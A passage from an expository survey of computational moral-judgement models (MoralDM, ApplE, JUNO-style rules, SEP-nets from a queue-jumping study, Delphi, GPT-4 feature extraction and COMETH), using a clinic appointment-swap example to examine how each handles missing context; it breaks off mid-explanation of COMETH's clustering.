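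In *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) designed a function to turn the state of the world into beliefs, but they did not implement it and typed the beliefs into the program instead. In their demonstration, changing these beliefs reversed an agent's moral judgement. The agent, named robin_hood, has a rule that generosity to a poor person is moral, and its beliefs list only Paul as poor. When another agent, little_john, gave to Peter, robin_hood classed the gift as unethical. They then gave robin_hood the beliefs of little_john, in which Peter is poor and Paul is rich. With its moral rules unchanged, robin_hood classed the same gift as ethical.

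### MoralDM and simplified English

MoralDM, a model of how people make moral decisions, was an early attempt to reduce the hand-coding. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) objected that writing cases in logic by hand is slow and takes expertise, and that it allows researchers to choose, perhaps unconsciously, a representation that makes their own example work. They used a language parser shared with several other projects and a general knowledge base of 1.2 million facts.

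In one of their cases, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp. Ordering it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. The team rewrote the story in short, simple sentences, and the parser semi-automatically converted these into predicates for the people, the convoy, the order and the deaths. The program inferred from these predicates a choice between giving the order and doing nothing. It scored the order at 900, for 1,000 lives saved minus 100 lost, and doing nothing at −900.

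A utilitarian program would now pick the higher number, but participants in psychological studies tended not to divert the convoy. Psychologists explain such answers by sacred values, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. MoralDM imitates this by comparing totals by order of magnitude, classing them as close together or far apart. When a sacred value is at stake, it counts a wider range of totals as close. In the convoy case, it treated 900 and −900 as close, so it disregarded the difference and chose inaction because ordering the diversion would cause deaths.

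MoralDM also looks for similar cases it has already solved. It compares the structure of the new case with each stored one, including what causes what, and rejects any match in which the totals are related differently. The convoy resembles a case in which moving road-safety funds would save 200 lives in one area and lose 50 in another. MoralDM had chosen not to move the funds, so the analogy also supported leaving the convoy alone. If the rules and the analogies disagree, the program follows the rules. If only one produces an answer, it uses that answer.

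The team tested the program against people's answers in published experiments. In the first test, it matched them in all eight scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants had preferred the option with the lower, worse total every time, so a program that always picked that option would also have matched them in all eight.

The second test used all 12 scenarios from one of the same studies, and MoralDM matched people's answers in 11. With rules alone it matched eight, and with analogies alone it matched 11. One scenario concerned Israeli settlements, and the program had no rule for recognising land as a sacred value. It lacked rules of that kind in four scenarios, but in three of them it still found the answer by analogy, for instance with a case about a nature preserve.

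The team also varied the number of stored cases from one to seven. With more cases, the analogies produced more correct answers and fewer failures to answer. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

A good deal of the work still needed a person. Dehghani and colleagues:

- rewrote the dilemmas in simplified English
- encoded eight of the 12 scenarios in the second test by hand, because the parser could not translate them
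- listed the known sacred values and wrote the rules for detecting them
- stored only the decisions that matched people's answers as examples for later cases

The eight hand-coded scenarios also bring back the worry about tailoring, since the shared parser was supposed to prevent it.

### A vocabulary for moral events

Each of these programs has its own vocabulary, but *ApplE* (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025) offers one that other systems could share. It is an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. Its two halves cover ethical theories and principles, and events.

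An event has a time, a place, a domain such as medicine, and agents. Each agent can have a role, such as doctor, and a moral intention. An active agent performs an action, and a passive agent is affected by it. The action has consequences, each with a severity, a utility and a duration, and it can uphold or violate principles such as doing good or avoiding harm. This structure covers much of what a moral judgement model needs, and it represents affected parties like Ben separately, as passive agents.

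Aijaz and colleagues illustrate it with a doctor who prescribes thirty tablets of a strong opioid to a teenager after dental surgery. The doctor means well and wants to save the patient repeated trips to the clinic, but doesn't fully understand how addictive the drug is and breaks a policy on dosage. The patient's pain eases, and the patient becomes addicted. A rule then computes a score:

score = (severity × utility × duration) + intention + principle violated + principle upheld

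If the score is below 0, the action is morally wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the addiction has severity 2, utility −1 and duration 2, which multiply to −4. The doctor's good intention adds 1, the violated duty to avoid harm subtracts 1, and the upheld duty to do good adds 1. The score is −3, so the prescription was morally wrong.

As printed, the rule takes one consequence, one violated principle and one upheld principle at a time. It never adds the pain relief to the addiction, and the doctor's second violation, of the principle of responsibility, doesn't lower the score. By contrast, ApplE's category of morally grey actions requires the positive and negative sides to balance exactly. Aijaz and colleagues accept that this may be too rigid when one option is only slightly better.

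Their tests showed that the ontology is logically consistent and that queries about the encoded cases return the expected answers. They did not test whether its moral classifications are accurate across many cases. Someone also has to enter the doctor, the intention, the consequences and their scores, because ApplE doesn't detect anything itself. Aijaz and colleagues admit that severity, utility and duration may be difficult to assign.

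### The swap in predicates

To see where such rules fail, suppose the clinic builds a JUNO-style agent for the swap between Ana and Ben. By default, treating Ana earlier has a utility of 1 and delaying Ben has a utility of −2. The belief "Ana is in pain" raises the first utility to 5, and the belief "Ben is in pain" lowers the second to −8. The agent approves the swap if the two utilities add up to more than 0.

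| Beliefs | Ana treated earlier | Ben delayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is in pain | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Only Ana is in pain | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Only Ben is in pain | 1 | −8 | −7 |
| Both are in pain | 5 | −8 | −3 |

Suppose the agent turns Ana down even though her pain is severe. The log shows a total of −1, which means the belief about her pain was missing. The rule that creates this belief requires a pain score of 4 or more at her last visit, and a month ago she scored 2. Having traced the mistake to this rule, the clinic can change it to count what Ana says in her message and leave everything else alone.

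Missing information about Ben is harder to spot. JUNO tests its guard formulas under a closed-world assumption, so anything not among its beliefs counts as false. If Ben is in pain but has never mentioned it, the agent approves the swap with a total of 3 and produces the same log as if he had said he felt fine. The clinic could add a predicate for whether anyone has asked Ben, but someone would have to think of it first. ApplE's standard language, OWL, instead treats an unstated fact as unknown. If nobody has entered a severity for Ben's delay, the scoring rule cannot use that consequence, and the missing severity is not counted as zero.

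Suppose Ben is not in pain, but has taken unpaid leave for the appointment and bought a train ticket. He tells the clinic this by email, but no predicate covers leave or tickets, so the agent's beliefs don't change and the total is still 3. Anyone who inspects the log will find that every belief is true and every rule worked as intended. Model checking could prove that the agent never approves a swap when both patients are in pain, but it would miss Ben's lost pay because it would search only the four combinations in the table.

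The clinic could add the predicate "Ben loses pay" and have it lower the utility of the delay to −6. But Ben might both lose pay and be in pain, and the two contexts would assign different utilities to the same delay. JUNO doesn't allow such conflicts between contexts that can hold at the same time, and Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues leave open how to resolve them. The clinic would need separate guard formulas for pain alone, lost pay alone and both. With five such features, it would need 31 formulas. Making lost pay a separate consequence with its own utility would avoid this, but contexts can't add consequences, so someone would have to edit the underlying model. They would also have to edit it to add the patient who would otherwise have had Ben's new slot.

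Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that ApplE's ontology might also lack a factor that would change the decision, though they say they don't readily expect this. The clinic example suggests such gaps would be fairly common, since people arrange their lives around appointments in more ways than a designer is likely to list. *Accounting for Context* (2026) makes a similar point about moral rules: an agent that follows them strictly can produce undesirable results in novel or unexpected situations.

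Some designs partly work around this limit. MoralDM used analogies to make up for some missing rules, but only after a person or the parser had put the relevant facts into predicates. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes an architecture in which an outside adviser, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, corrects the agent's behaviour and gives reasons, which the system uses to update its moral reasoning. The clinic's system could learn about unpaid leave this way, though probably only after someone had lost a day's wages.

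*NAEL* (2025) proposes using neural networks to infer the context from sensor data and pass it to a symbolic reasoning layer. The networks might detect patterns that nobody had listed, but the reasoning layer would still need a symbol for lost pay before it could weigh that loss against Ana's pain. A language model could read Ben's email without a predicate for unpaid leave, but the clinic could no longer trace a verdict back to a rule in a few steps, which is how the mistake about Ana's pain score was found.

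## A model that combines scenario facts with people's wellbeing ratings

Ben's unpaid leave had no effect on the clinic's verdict because no predicate covered it. A rating of how much worse off the swap would leave him could reflect the lost pay, the train ticket and anything else that bothers him, without anyone listing those facts in advance. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) built a model that uses a few facts about a situation and several ratings of how an action affects people to predict whether a person would find the action acceptable. They studied queue-jumping, which is close to what Ana wants to do.

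### Conditional preferences

The model extends the conditional preference network (CP-net), which records what someone prefers under particular conditions, all else being equal. For example, "I prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat" compares two meals with meat that differ only in the wine.

Each variable in a CP-net is a point in a diagram. An arrow runs from one variable, the parent, to any variable whose preferences depend on it. Each variable has a table that ranks its values for every combination of its parents' values. Awad and colleagues give the example of John, who is first in a queue when someone asks to go ahead of him. At an airport, John always refuses for security reasons. Elsewhere, his answer depends on whether he is running late.

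| Where John is | Whether he is late | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | On time | Refuse |
| Airport | Late | Refuse |
| Elsewhere | On time | Agree |
| Elsewhere | Late | Refuse |

John also prefers being on time to being late, but has no preference between places. Software compares two outcomes by looking for a chain of changes from one to the other, where each change replaces a single value with a less preferred one. Away from the airport, the chain runs from "on time, agrees" to "on time, refuses", then to "late, refuses" and "late, agrees". No chain connects an airport outcome to an outcome elsewhere, so the CP-net does not rank one against the other.

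Finding the best outcome is quick if the arrows don't form a loop. The software goes through the variables in order, parents first, and picks the most preferred value for each. Deciding which of two arbitrary outcomes is better can take far longer.

A CP-net records the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. Ben could use one to state that he prefers his current appointment if he has already bought a ticket, but not to state how much the change would hurt him. Awad and colleagues also object that a standard CP-net has only preference variables. Any reasoning about the context or the consequences therefore has to happen outside it.

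### Scenario, evaluation and preference variables

Their extension is the SEP-net, short for scenario-evaluation-preference network. It has three kinds of variable:

| Kind of variable | Example from the queue study | What it may depend on | What sets its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The reason for cutting in | Nothing | The situation |
| Evaluation | How much worse off the last person in line is | Scenario variables and other evaluation variables | An evaluation function |
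| Preference | Whether cutting in is acceptable | Variables of any kind | A preference table, as in a CP-net |

Again, the arrows must not form a loop. Finding the best outcome takes three steps:

1. Choose a scenario, which fixes all the scenario variables.
2. Set each evaluation variable to its estimated value for that scenario.
3. Pick the most preferred value of each preference variable, given everything set so far.

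Two outcomes are comparable only if they have the same scenario and the same evaluation values. A SEP-net can therefore rank "allow" above "refuse" within a case, but it cannot rank a case at a deli against a case at an airport. If the only preference variable is a yes-or-no choice, the third step amounts to looking up a verdict.

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the work, defined an evaluation function as one that estimates the variable's value. In the 2024 definition, the function takes a value that someone has already given and converts it, depending on the scenario, into a number between 0 and 1. The wellbeing estimate therefore has to come from outside the function.

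### A fast route and a slow route

Because preference variables may depend on variables of any kind, a SEP-net can produce a verdict by two routes. The fast route bases the verdict directly on the scenario. John takes this route at the airport when he refuses without working out how the delay would affect anyone. The slow route uses the scenario to estimate the consequences, then bases the verdict on those estimates.

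The two routes come from dual-process theories in psychology, in which people make some judgements quickly and automatically and others by slower deliberation. On the usual account of moral judgement, people apply rules such as "no stealing" when they think fast and weigh costs and benefits when they think slowly. Awad and colleagues propose two ways in which people also use slow thinking to work out when to break a rule.

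One way to judge whether breaking a moral rule is acceptable is to look at the outcome. Hitting people is generally wrong, but shoving someone out of the path of a train saves their life. The other is to ask what people would agree to. Taking things from a colleague's desk is generally wrong, but taking some coffee may be fine if the colleague would consent, perhaps because they expect to run out one day too. This second approach comes from contractualism, a family of moral theories about which arrangements people could accept for their mutual benefit.

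The study tests for agreement by universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. If the result would be bad, the person is claiming a privilege they could not grant to everyone. Universalization can count against an action even when the action's own consequences are good. Suppose Ana's pain is much worse than Ben's, so a single swap does more good than harm. But if every patient in Ana's position could take over another patient's confirmed slot, nobody could safely book leave or a train around an appointment.

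### The queue study

In 2020, Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They kept the data from 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined standing in one of three queues: at a deli (12 scenarios), for a single-person bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). In each scenario, someone wanted to cut in for a different reason.

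In one deli scenario, five people are waiting to order from the only cashier. A customer who is already eating soup drops his spoon and wants to ask for another one without waiting. Participants answered yes or no to whether this was OK. They also rated the effects on a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) through 0 (not affected) to +50 (a lot better off). The ratings covered:

- the person cutting in
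- the first person in line, someone in the middle and the last person
- everyone in line combined
- people who come to the deli, if everyone in the same situation cut in (the universalization question)

Participants also rated how likely the situation was to arise on a given day, from 0 to 100. Half the participants gave their verdicts first and half gave their ratings first. The order made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, though with only 60 to 70 people per group, the test could have missed moderate effects. In the scenario where a customer wanted to ask questions about a catering order for the following week, 24% of one group approved, compared with 38% of the other.

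The researchers themselves coded whether the person in each scenario had already waited once and whether they wanted the main service that the queue was for. They call the second code a rough approximation, because people can disagree about what a queue is for. At the deli, for instance, the main service might be buying food or getting anything at all from the cashier.

The approval rates below come from the shares of answers in the paper's appendix. Those shares fit about 400 respondents rather than 301, so they may include people who failed the attention check.

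| Why the person wants to cut in | Wants the main service | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
| Dropped a spoon and needs another | No | 85% |
| Wants a refill of tap water | No | 56% |
| Has questions about next week's catering order | No | 31% |
| Wants to buy another soda | Yes | 31% |
| Wants to order a sandwich | Yes | 21% |
| Has a flight in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
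| Has a flight in 3 hours | Yes | 19% |

A strict rule against cutting in would produce low approval in every scenario. Awad and colleagues also consider a more refined rule that allows people to cut in unless they want the main service. They reject it because approval varies by degree instead of splitting neatly into yes and no. The appendix contains stronger evidence against the rule than they point out. Across all 25 scenarios, the refined rule matches about 56% of the answers, while approving every request matches 58%. The rule fails for the diabetic customer, who wants to buy food and nearly always gets approval, and for the catering questions, which don't involve a purchase that day.

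### From facts to a verdict

The team built two SEP-nets from these data, both using only two scenario variables, the location and the reason. The simpler one, SEP-Table, divides the ratings on each question into four ranges, each containing roughly a quarter of the ratings. For each scenario and each range, it looks up the verdict that most people in the training data gave. Each rating produces one vote for or against, and the majority wins. SEP-Table leaves out the rating for the person cutting in, because the team concluded that it didn't affect the verdicts.

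For the customer who wants more tap water, the facts are the location (a deli) and the reason (a refill). The example below uses the real ranges for a participant's ratings, but the ratings and the votes are invented because the paper doesn't print the lookup tables.

| Question | Rating | Range | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in line | −10 | −20 to 0 | OK |
| First person | −15 | −50 to −12 | Not OK |
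| Middle person | −10 | −18 to −5 | OK |
| Last person | −5 | −20 to 0 | OK |
| Universalization | −30 | −50 to −25 | Not OK |
| Likelihood | 70 | 63 to 79 | OK |

The vote is four to two, so the model predicts that this participant will allow the refill. If the participant lowers the rating for the last person to −25, it falls into the bottom range. If most people in that range refused, the vote becomes three to three, and the model breaks the tie with the more common verdict for that location. People at the deli approved 62% of requests, so the model still predicts "OK". At the airport they approved 48%, so the model would predict a refusal after a tie there. If the rating for the middle person also drops, to −20, and most people in that range refused too, the vote is four to two against.

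The model always uses the wellbeing ratings first. Location does not count separately towards the verdict, so the fast route from scenario to verdict serves only to break ties.

The vote also discards most of the information about how badly someone fares. Lowering the first person's rating from −15 to −50 doesn't change the result, because both numbers fall in the same range. One person's severe loss can outweigh several small gains in a utilitarian sum, but here it never counts for more than one vote.

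### Which ratings predicted the verdict

People who gave worse ratings were less likely to approve. The universalization rating correlated most strongly with the verdict, and Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that participants asked themselves what would happen if everyone did the same. The correlation can't establish that, because someone who had already decided against the request might also have rated it poorly. The lack of an order effect doesn't rule this out, since people may form an opinion as soon as they read the scenario.

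The ratings for the first, middle and last person correlated strongly with one another, so they measured much the same thing. Yet these three ratings and the one for the whole line make up four of the six votes, while universalization, the best single predictor, has only one.

The team tested each question separately by comparing participants who judged the same scenario but whose ratings fell in different ranges. Four ranges make six pairs to compare, so the 25 scenarios give 150 comparisons per question. Chance alone would make about 7 or 8 of these statistically significant. The universalization question had 62 significant comparisons, and the question about the welfare of the person cutting in had 17. Awad and colleagues conclude that participants generally thought about the burden on others and not about the benefit to the person cutting in.

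That conclusion is probably too strong, because these comparisons can only pick up disagreements about the same scenario. If everyone agrees that a diabetic customer badly needs sugar, the need could decide the verdict without showing up in the test. In a comparison between scenarios, however, approval was 59% for the traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes and 19% for the one whose flight leaves in 3 hours. The ratings for people in line and the universalization ratings did not differ significantly between these two cases, but the ratings for the traveller and the likelihood of the situation did. The traveller's need is the most natural explanation for the difference in approval.

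The evidence for the fast route has a similar problem. Verdicts at the airport differed significantly from those at the deli and the bathroom, and Awad and colleagues treat this as a direct effect of location. But each location had its own list of reasons for cutting in line, and the test combined four from each, so it can't separate stricter attitudes at airports from weaker reasons there.

### Accuracy against other methods

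The team tested whether the models could predict a participant's verdict from the location, the reason and that participant's own ratings. They divided the data into five parts, trained each model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

The four competing methods were:

- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and builds each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones
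- a random forest, which combines trees that it builds independently
- a support vector machine, which looks for a boundary that separates the yes answers from the no answers
- VORACE, a group of 100 neural networks that vote

The second SEP-net, SEP-SVM, replaces the lookup tables with a small support vector machine for each question and scenario.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Training time |
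|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.70% | 0.733 | 22 ms |
| XGBoost | 78.70% | 0.731 | 109 ms |
| SEP-SVM | 78.34% | 0.722 | 259 ms |
| Random forest | 76.51% | 0.712 | 303 ms |
| VORACE | 71.66% | 0.662 | 182 s |
| Single support vector machine | 71.15% | 0.649 | 6.2 s |

The F1 score combines two measures: how many of the positive predictions were correct, and how many of the actual positives the model found.

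The 2024 paper claims in one place that the model outperforms "the competitors" and in another that it beats "most" standard methods, but the results support only the second claim. SEP-Table and XGBoost have the same accuracy to four decimal places. Their F1 scores differ by about 0.002, while the scores varied by around 0.04 between the five test parts. SEP-SVM is slightly less accurate than XGBoost. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025) briefly summarises the work and correctly describes SEP-Table as matching XGBoost in accuracy and training much faster, although the abstract repeats the broader claim. The 2024 comparison also used default settings for the competing methods, so some might do better after tuning.

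The paper doesn't compare SEP-Table with simply predicting the majority verdict for each scenario, which would match about 72% of the answers in the appendix without using any ratings. Most of SEP-Table's accuracy therefore comes from information about which scenario is being judged, and the ratings add about 7 percentage points. The 72% figure is rough because it uses the roughly 400 respondents in the appendix and holds no answers back for testing. It still suggests that VORACE and the single support vector machine are weak competitors, because both score slightly below it.

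The published scores fit the data only if "positive" means a refusal. On that reading, SEP-Table correctly predicted 69% of the refusals and wrongly predicted approval for the other 31%. In nearly a third of the cases where the participant objected, an agent that relied on these predictions would let someone cut in.

Even a perfect score would only show that the model can predict people's opinions. Awad and colleagues describe the work as descriptive ethics, which studies what people think is right or wrong rather than what is right or wrong.

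### What an agent would have to find out

For a person using such a system, the test arrangement would be a poor bargain. The participant enters six ratings, and the model predicts the yes or no that the participant could have given in one click. The model would save effort only if the agent obtained the inputs some other way. It would need:

- **The facts.** The researchers wrote the scenarios and labelled each with a location and a reason. An agent that receives a message from Ana would have to work out the reason itself, perhaps with a language model.
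- **The ratings.** Participants supplied all of them. An agent would have to ask someone or replace the ratings with machine estimates, which may be less accurate.
- **The questions.** The researchers decided whose welfare to ask about. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that for other rules someone would have to determine the evaluation variables again.
- **Past verdicts.** SEP-Table learned from roughly a hundred people's answers to each scenario.

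Awad and colleagues suggest that the whole process could be automated using collected data. They presumably mean building the network, because a finished SEP-net would still need ratings for each new case.

The ratings in the study were also guesses about how imaginary strangers would feel, not reports from people who had lost their place in a real queue. About a quarter of the ratings put the first person in line more than 20 points better off. That makes sense when someone goes to the front to report that the bathroom has run out of toilet paper, but only about four of the 25 scenarios so clearly help the people waiting, so some participants may have misread the scale.

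A bigger obstacle is that SEP-Table has a separate set of lookup tables for each reason. If someone wants to cut in because their child is lost, the model has no table for that reason, whatever the ratings are. This problem did not show up in the test because the model already had other people's answers to every scenario. Awad and colleagues argue that people can judge queue-jumping in situations they have never met, so they must rely on a general understanding and not on a memorised list of exceptions, which is closer to how SEP-Table works. A version that pooled the ratings across all reasons could handle a new one, but the team did not report testing that.

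Awad and colleagues hope the approach will extend to other rules, such as those of organisations and religions, but say this would take much more experimental and computational work. They note that the model doesn't represent uncertainty, handles only one verdict at a time and has no variables for values such as fairness. They add that the participants may not be typical, since the team collected no demographic data about them. Experts could add strict constraints to a SEP-net by hand, but the authors warn that sensitive uses such as health care would need careful modelling.

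At the clinic, a direct copy of the published network would not count Ana's rating, because she is the one cutting in. It would count Ben's rating, which could reflect his lost pay. But it would probably treat ratings of −15 and −50 the same, so it could not distinguish a minor harm from a severe one.

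## Extracting moral features from text with language models

In the queue study, researchers read and labelled every scenario themselves. A language model can do that reading instead. Some designers have the model give a verdict directly from a description. Others have it fill in values for named features, such as how much worse off each person would be, and leave the verdict to a separate model simple enough for a person to follow.

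### Straight from text to verdict

Delphi is the best-known program that gives a verdict directly. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, and anyone could type a short description of an action and get back a phrase such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in the journal version of their paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

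The team trained a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. This collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines four older datasets, one of which supplies about 1.5 million of the judgements. The people who made the judgements were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

Delphi's verdicts change with the context, although nobody gave it a list of features. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child". It labels "throwing a metal ball" dangerous and "throwing a meat ball" rude. In JUNO, someone would need to write a predicate for each of these differences.

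The team tested Delphi on 259 situations that add context to simple actions. Whenever the added words shifted people's judgements, Delphi's verdict shifted in the same direction. The size of the shift matched too in 74.5% of cases.

Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.8% for Delphi. They describe this as the share of predictions that match crowdworkers' labels, but the chart behind it shows results from a looser test, in which three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible and the majority view counted. GPT-3, a general-purpose model, scored 60.2% without examples in the prompt and 82.8% with them. GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Delphi had the advantage of training on the same kind of questions and answers, and the other models are now several generations old.

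To look for failures, the team also gave Delphi 8,094 statements that some group has some human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, and with 6.1% of those about economic status. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall rate to 0.2%. The original wording can be read as describing how the world is or how it ought to be, and Delphi's output, a label and a short phrase, doesn't show which reading produced the disagreement.

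### Context that the sentence leaves out

Within a month of Delphi's release, Talat and five co-authors criticised it in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). The published version of the argument is *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022). They object that Delphi judges a snippet of text as a stand-in for a situation. "Stealing money if you are bored", for example, leaves out who steals, from whom and how much.

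Talat and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. They add that it may be impossible to determine in advance which kinds of context a moral decision requires. That would also be a problem for any program that works from a fixed list of features.

In the journal version of the Delphi paper, much of the training data pairs an action with a situation or an intention. Jiang and colleagues also found that training on a mix of simple and more complex examples produced better accuracy than training on seven times as many simple ones (89.7% against 87.1%). Together with the 259 test situations, these indirect findings are good evidence that Delphi uses the context in a sentence.

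Delphi doesn't overcome the objection about context that nobody wrote down. If the clinic's agent queried it about "moving a patient's appointment to help someone in more pain", Delphi would return a verdict without indicating that Ben's unpaid leave, his consent or a free slot at ten might matter. It can class an action as discretionary, but that label means the choice is up to the individual, so it doesn't flag an incomplete description.

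The two teams also disagree about what belongs in the training data. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "it's bad", which Talat and colleagues regard as health advice, not a moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection by arguing that moral psychologists have found no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions, though this supports including table manners better than it supports including allergies.

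Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts what people think and is not ready to be an authority on what to do. Talat and colleagues reply that any program that issues moral judgements is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. They compare crowdsourced ethics to a contest to guess an ox's weight, where the average guess came close because the ox had a true weight. Moral questions have no such measurement to check answers against, and societies have often revised majority views through debate. On either account, the 92.8% measures how often Delphi agrees with a particular group of people, not how often it is right.

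Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid that makes some of the reasoning visible. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it splits the phrase into "shooting a bear" and "save your child", generates paraphrases and collects Delphi's verdict on each piece. Another program infers likely unstated facts, such as that the person has a gun. Hand-written rules, taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten principles of common morality, then check for things like killing and pain. The hybrid links conflicting verdicts and searches for the overall verdict that satisfies the most logical constraints.

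This version was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of deliberately tricky, morally charged questions and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. A person can trace its verdict to particular rules and pieces of the sentence, but the verdicts on most of those pieces still come from Delphi.

### Features from the language model, verdict from a formula

In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024), GPT-4 is used only to read the text and assign values to named features. A regression or a formula from moral psychology then combines those values into a verdict. Levine also worked on Delphi and on the queue study.

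The main test used 148 short stories about breaking a rule. Some involve cutting in line. In others, a stranger offers a man money to damage his neighbour's property. The rest are set at a summer camp that has banned cannonballing into the pool because the splashes ruin the art in a nearby tent. In one of these, a girl cannonballs in because a bee is attacking her. Many people had judged each story, and the model had to predict what share of them approved.

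In one version of the method, GPT-4 chooses the features as well as filling them in:

1. The researchers give GPT-4 all the stories about one rule and ask what information matters most for deciding whether the action is acceptable. They ask only for information that GPT-4 can find in the stories or infer from them.
2. GPT-4 picks a format for each feature: yes or no, a scale from −50 to 50, or a number.
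3. In a separate conversation for each story, GPT-4 gives every feature a value, or "n/a" if the value is unknown.
4. A linear regression learns a weight for each feature from people's judgements.

For the stories about Hank, GPT-4 came up with features such as whether anyone had threatened his son. A second version takes its features from earlier psychological studies. One question about the pool is whether the children in the art tent will get distracted. The researchers code its four possible answers, from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", as 1 to 4.

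A third version uses the same features but replaces the regression with an existing psychological model where there is one. For the queue stories, this is a SEP-net. For the property stories, it is a formula with two features, the stranger's offer and the cost of repairing the damage:

probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ × (offer − β × cost)))

β is the number of dollars the stranger must offer to make up for each dollar of damage, and γ sets how sharply predicted approval changes as the offer passes that amount. Suppose β is 2, γ is 0.01, and the stranger offers $1,000. If GPT-4 estimates the repairs at $400, the bracket is 1,000 − 800 = 200, and the predicted approval is 88%. If it estimates $600, the bracket is −200 and the predicted approval is 12%. Anyone who doubts the prediction can check GPT-4's estimate against a builder's quote.

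The table compares these versions with GPT-4 alone. Accuracy is the percentage of correct verdicts, and error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of people who approved.

| Who chooses the features | Who supplies the values | What gives the verdict | Accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | GPT-4 | 84.3% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Regression | 83.3% | 0.10 |
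| Researchers | GPT-4 | Regression | 84.1% | 0.10 |
| Researchers | GPT-4 | Psychological models | 84.1% | 0.11 |
| Researchers | People | Psychological models | 88.1% | 0.08 |

Splitting the task produced much better estimates of how many people would approve of an action, but it did not produce more correct verdicts. If 60% of people approve, a prediction of 95% counts as correct but is off by 35 percentage points. For an agent that has to recognise contested cases, better estimates are more useful than more correct verdicts.

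Part of that gain may come from the training rather than the features, because the regression was fitted to people's judgements of these stories and GPT-4 alone was given none. Kwon and colleagues also don't mention holding any stories back for testing, so the regression may have been tested on the same judgements it was fitted to.

The last two rows of the table are a rare direct comparison of automatic inference with user-supplied inputs. They use the same features and psychological models, and differ only in whether GPT-4 or people supplied the values. Accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with people's values, a difference of five or six stories. People's values have an advantage in this comparison because the target is also people's opinion, and people who misjudge a cost in the same way tend to reach the same verdict.

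Kwon and colleagues found signs of this. People often overestimated the cost of repairs, while GPT-4's estimates were close to the true figures. In a second experiment, about overfishing, the verdict depended on how much harm would follow if everyone who wanted to use a powerful new hook did so. People expected the catch to decline even when the number of users was only approaching the danger level, while GPT-4 followed the researchers' figures precisely.

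More accurate features therefore predicted people's verdicts slightly worse, with an average error of 0.13, compared with 0.06 when the program used people's own estimates. GPT-4 alone did far worse, with an error of 0.44 and half its verdicts wrong. A clinic that wants to know how long Ben will have to wait should prefer the accurate number, even if it makes the program worse at predicting what the public would say.

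This design could at least take in Ben's email about his lost pay. If the clinic gave a language model a year of rescheduling requests, the model might well list "loses income" as a feature. But it lists only what it can find in those requests or infer from them, so a problem that patients rarely mention may never become a feature.

Missing values are a further risk. The regression replaces "n/a" with the average for that feature, so if nobody knows how much pain Ben is in, the program treats him as being in average pain. JUNO would treat him as having no pain. Either way, the program can return a confident verdict based on a pain level that nobody has checked.

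### Learning contexts from people's judgements

Kwon and colleagues learned a separate model for each rule. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues present COMETH, a program that also learns which situations belong together, in *Morality is Contextual* (2025). They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They chose ambiguous cases, where the answer depends heavily on the details. Each of 101 participants labelled about 50 scenarios "blame", "neutral" or "support", giving roughly 17 judgements per scenario.

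COMETH works in five steps:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, and software groups the scenarios by action.
2. Within each action, the program clusters scenarios that people judged in similar proportions. Each cluster is a "moral context".
3. A language model reads the clusters and proposes five short features for each, such as "armed attacker", without using moral terms.
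4. The language model marks every feature as present or absent in every scenario.
5. The program learns a weight for each feature and uses the features to match a scenario to a cluster. It then predicts that cluster's most common judgement.

COMETH uses "context" in an unusual sense, to mean a set of scenarios that received similar judgements, perhaps for quite different reasons. The features come afterwards, as a possible explanation for the similarity. In JUNO, a context is a set of facts, such as night-time with everyone asleep.

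The clustering compares distributions of judgements using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible judgement, it multiplies the new scenario's share by the logarithm of that share divided by the cluster's share, then adds the results:

divergence = sum over judgements of (scenario share × ln(scenario share ÷ cluster share))

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Morlat and colleagues give the example of a farmer who shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. These are the figures for that scenario and for the cluster it joined:

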